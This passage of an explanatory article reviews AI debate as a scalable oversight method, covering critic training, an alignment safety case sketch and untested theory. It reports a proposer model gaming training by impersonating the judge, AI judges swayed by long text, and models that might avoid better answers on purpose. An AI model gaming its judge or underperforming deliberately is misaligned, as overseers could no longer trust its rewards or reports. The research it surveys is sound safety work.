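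The DeepMind team, by contrast, concluded from preliminary experiments that training the critic, Bob, together with Alice was essential. When the critic did not learn, the results were no better than without a critic, and sometimes worse.

The difference in methods may explain the disagreement. In best-of-N, the proposer chooses among solutions to one question at a time, so it can't learn a trick that works across questions. In training, Alice can discover such a trick, as she did when she impersonated the judge, and a critic that never changes can't adapt to it. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect tricks of this kind and plan to compare it with full training runs.

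### What a theorem leaves to training

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl and colleagues considered what developers would need to show in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. According to Elasky and colleagues, the sketched case depends on debate providing a reward that developers can trust, and on further assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments. A theorem about a protocol can at most establish which strategies should win, so the rest is left to experiments.

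The evidence on the reward is mixed. People and some AI judges make better decisions after a debate, at least on some tasks, but long or emphatic text easily sways AI judges. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking in advance whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge examines what the critic says.

Convergence means that training settles on a good strategy. In DeepMind's experiment, debate training settled at a lower accuracy than training on the correct answers did, and the team doesn't know why. Exploration is a separate requirement, because training can reinforce only what a model tries, so the model won't learn to give a better answer that it misses by chance or avoids on purpose.

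A search of recent preprints found no experiment on whether models produce obfuscated arguments without being told to. Most existing experiments could hardly detect the problem, since they use tasks that a single critique can settle. Elasky and colleagues say that the concern doesn't directly apply to their protocol, because it comes from theory that assumes a different debate structure and specific gaps in computing power that their setup doesn't have.

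The experiments also leave most of the later theory untested. In Khan et al. and Carro et al., two debaters argued for assigned answers. DeepMind, Arcadia Alignment and Elasky et al. mostly used one solution and one critique, with or without rebuttals. The theorems require debaters to break a claim into subclaims and pursue one of them, but none of these experiments had debaters do that. Guan and Hou tried it with small models, which learned very little.

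There is also little experience outside research. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. The DeepMind team wants to try tasks without a clear right answer next, such as open-ended research, where developers would need debate most. Without known answers to check against, it will also be harder to tell whether the judge is being hacked.
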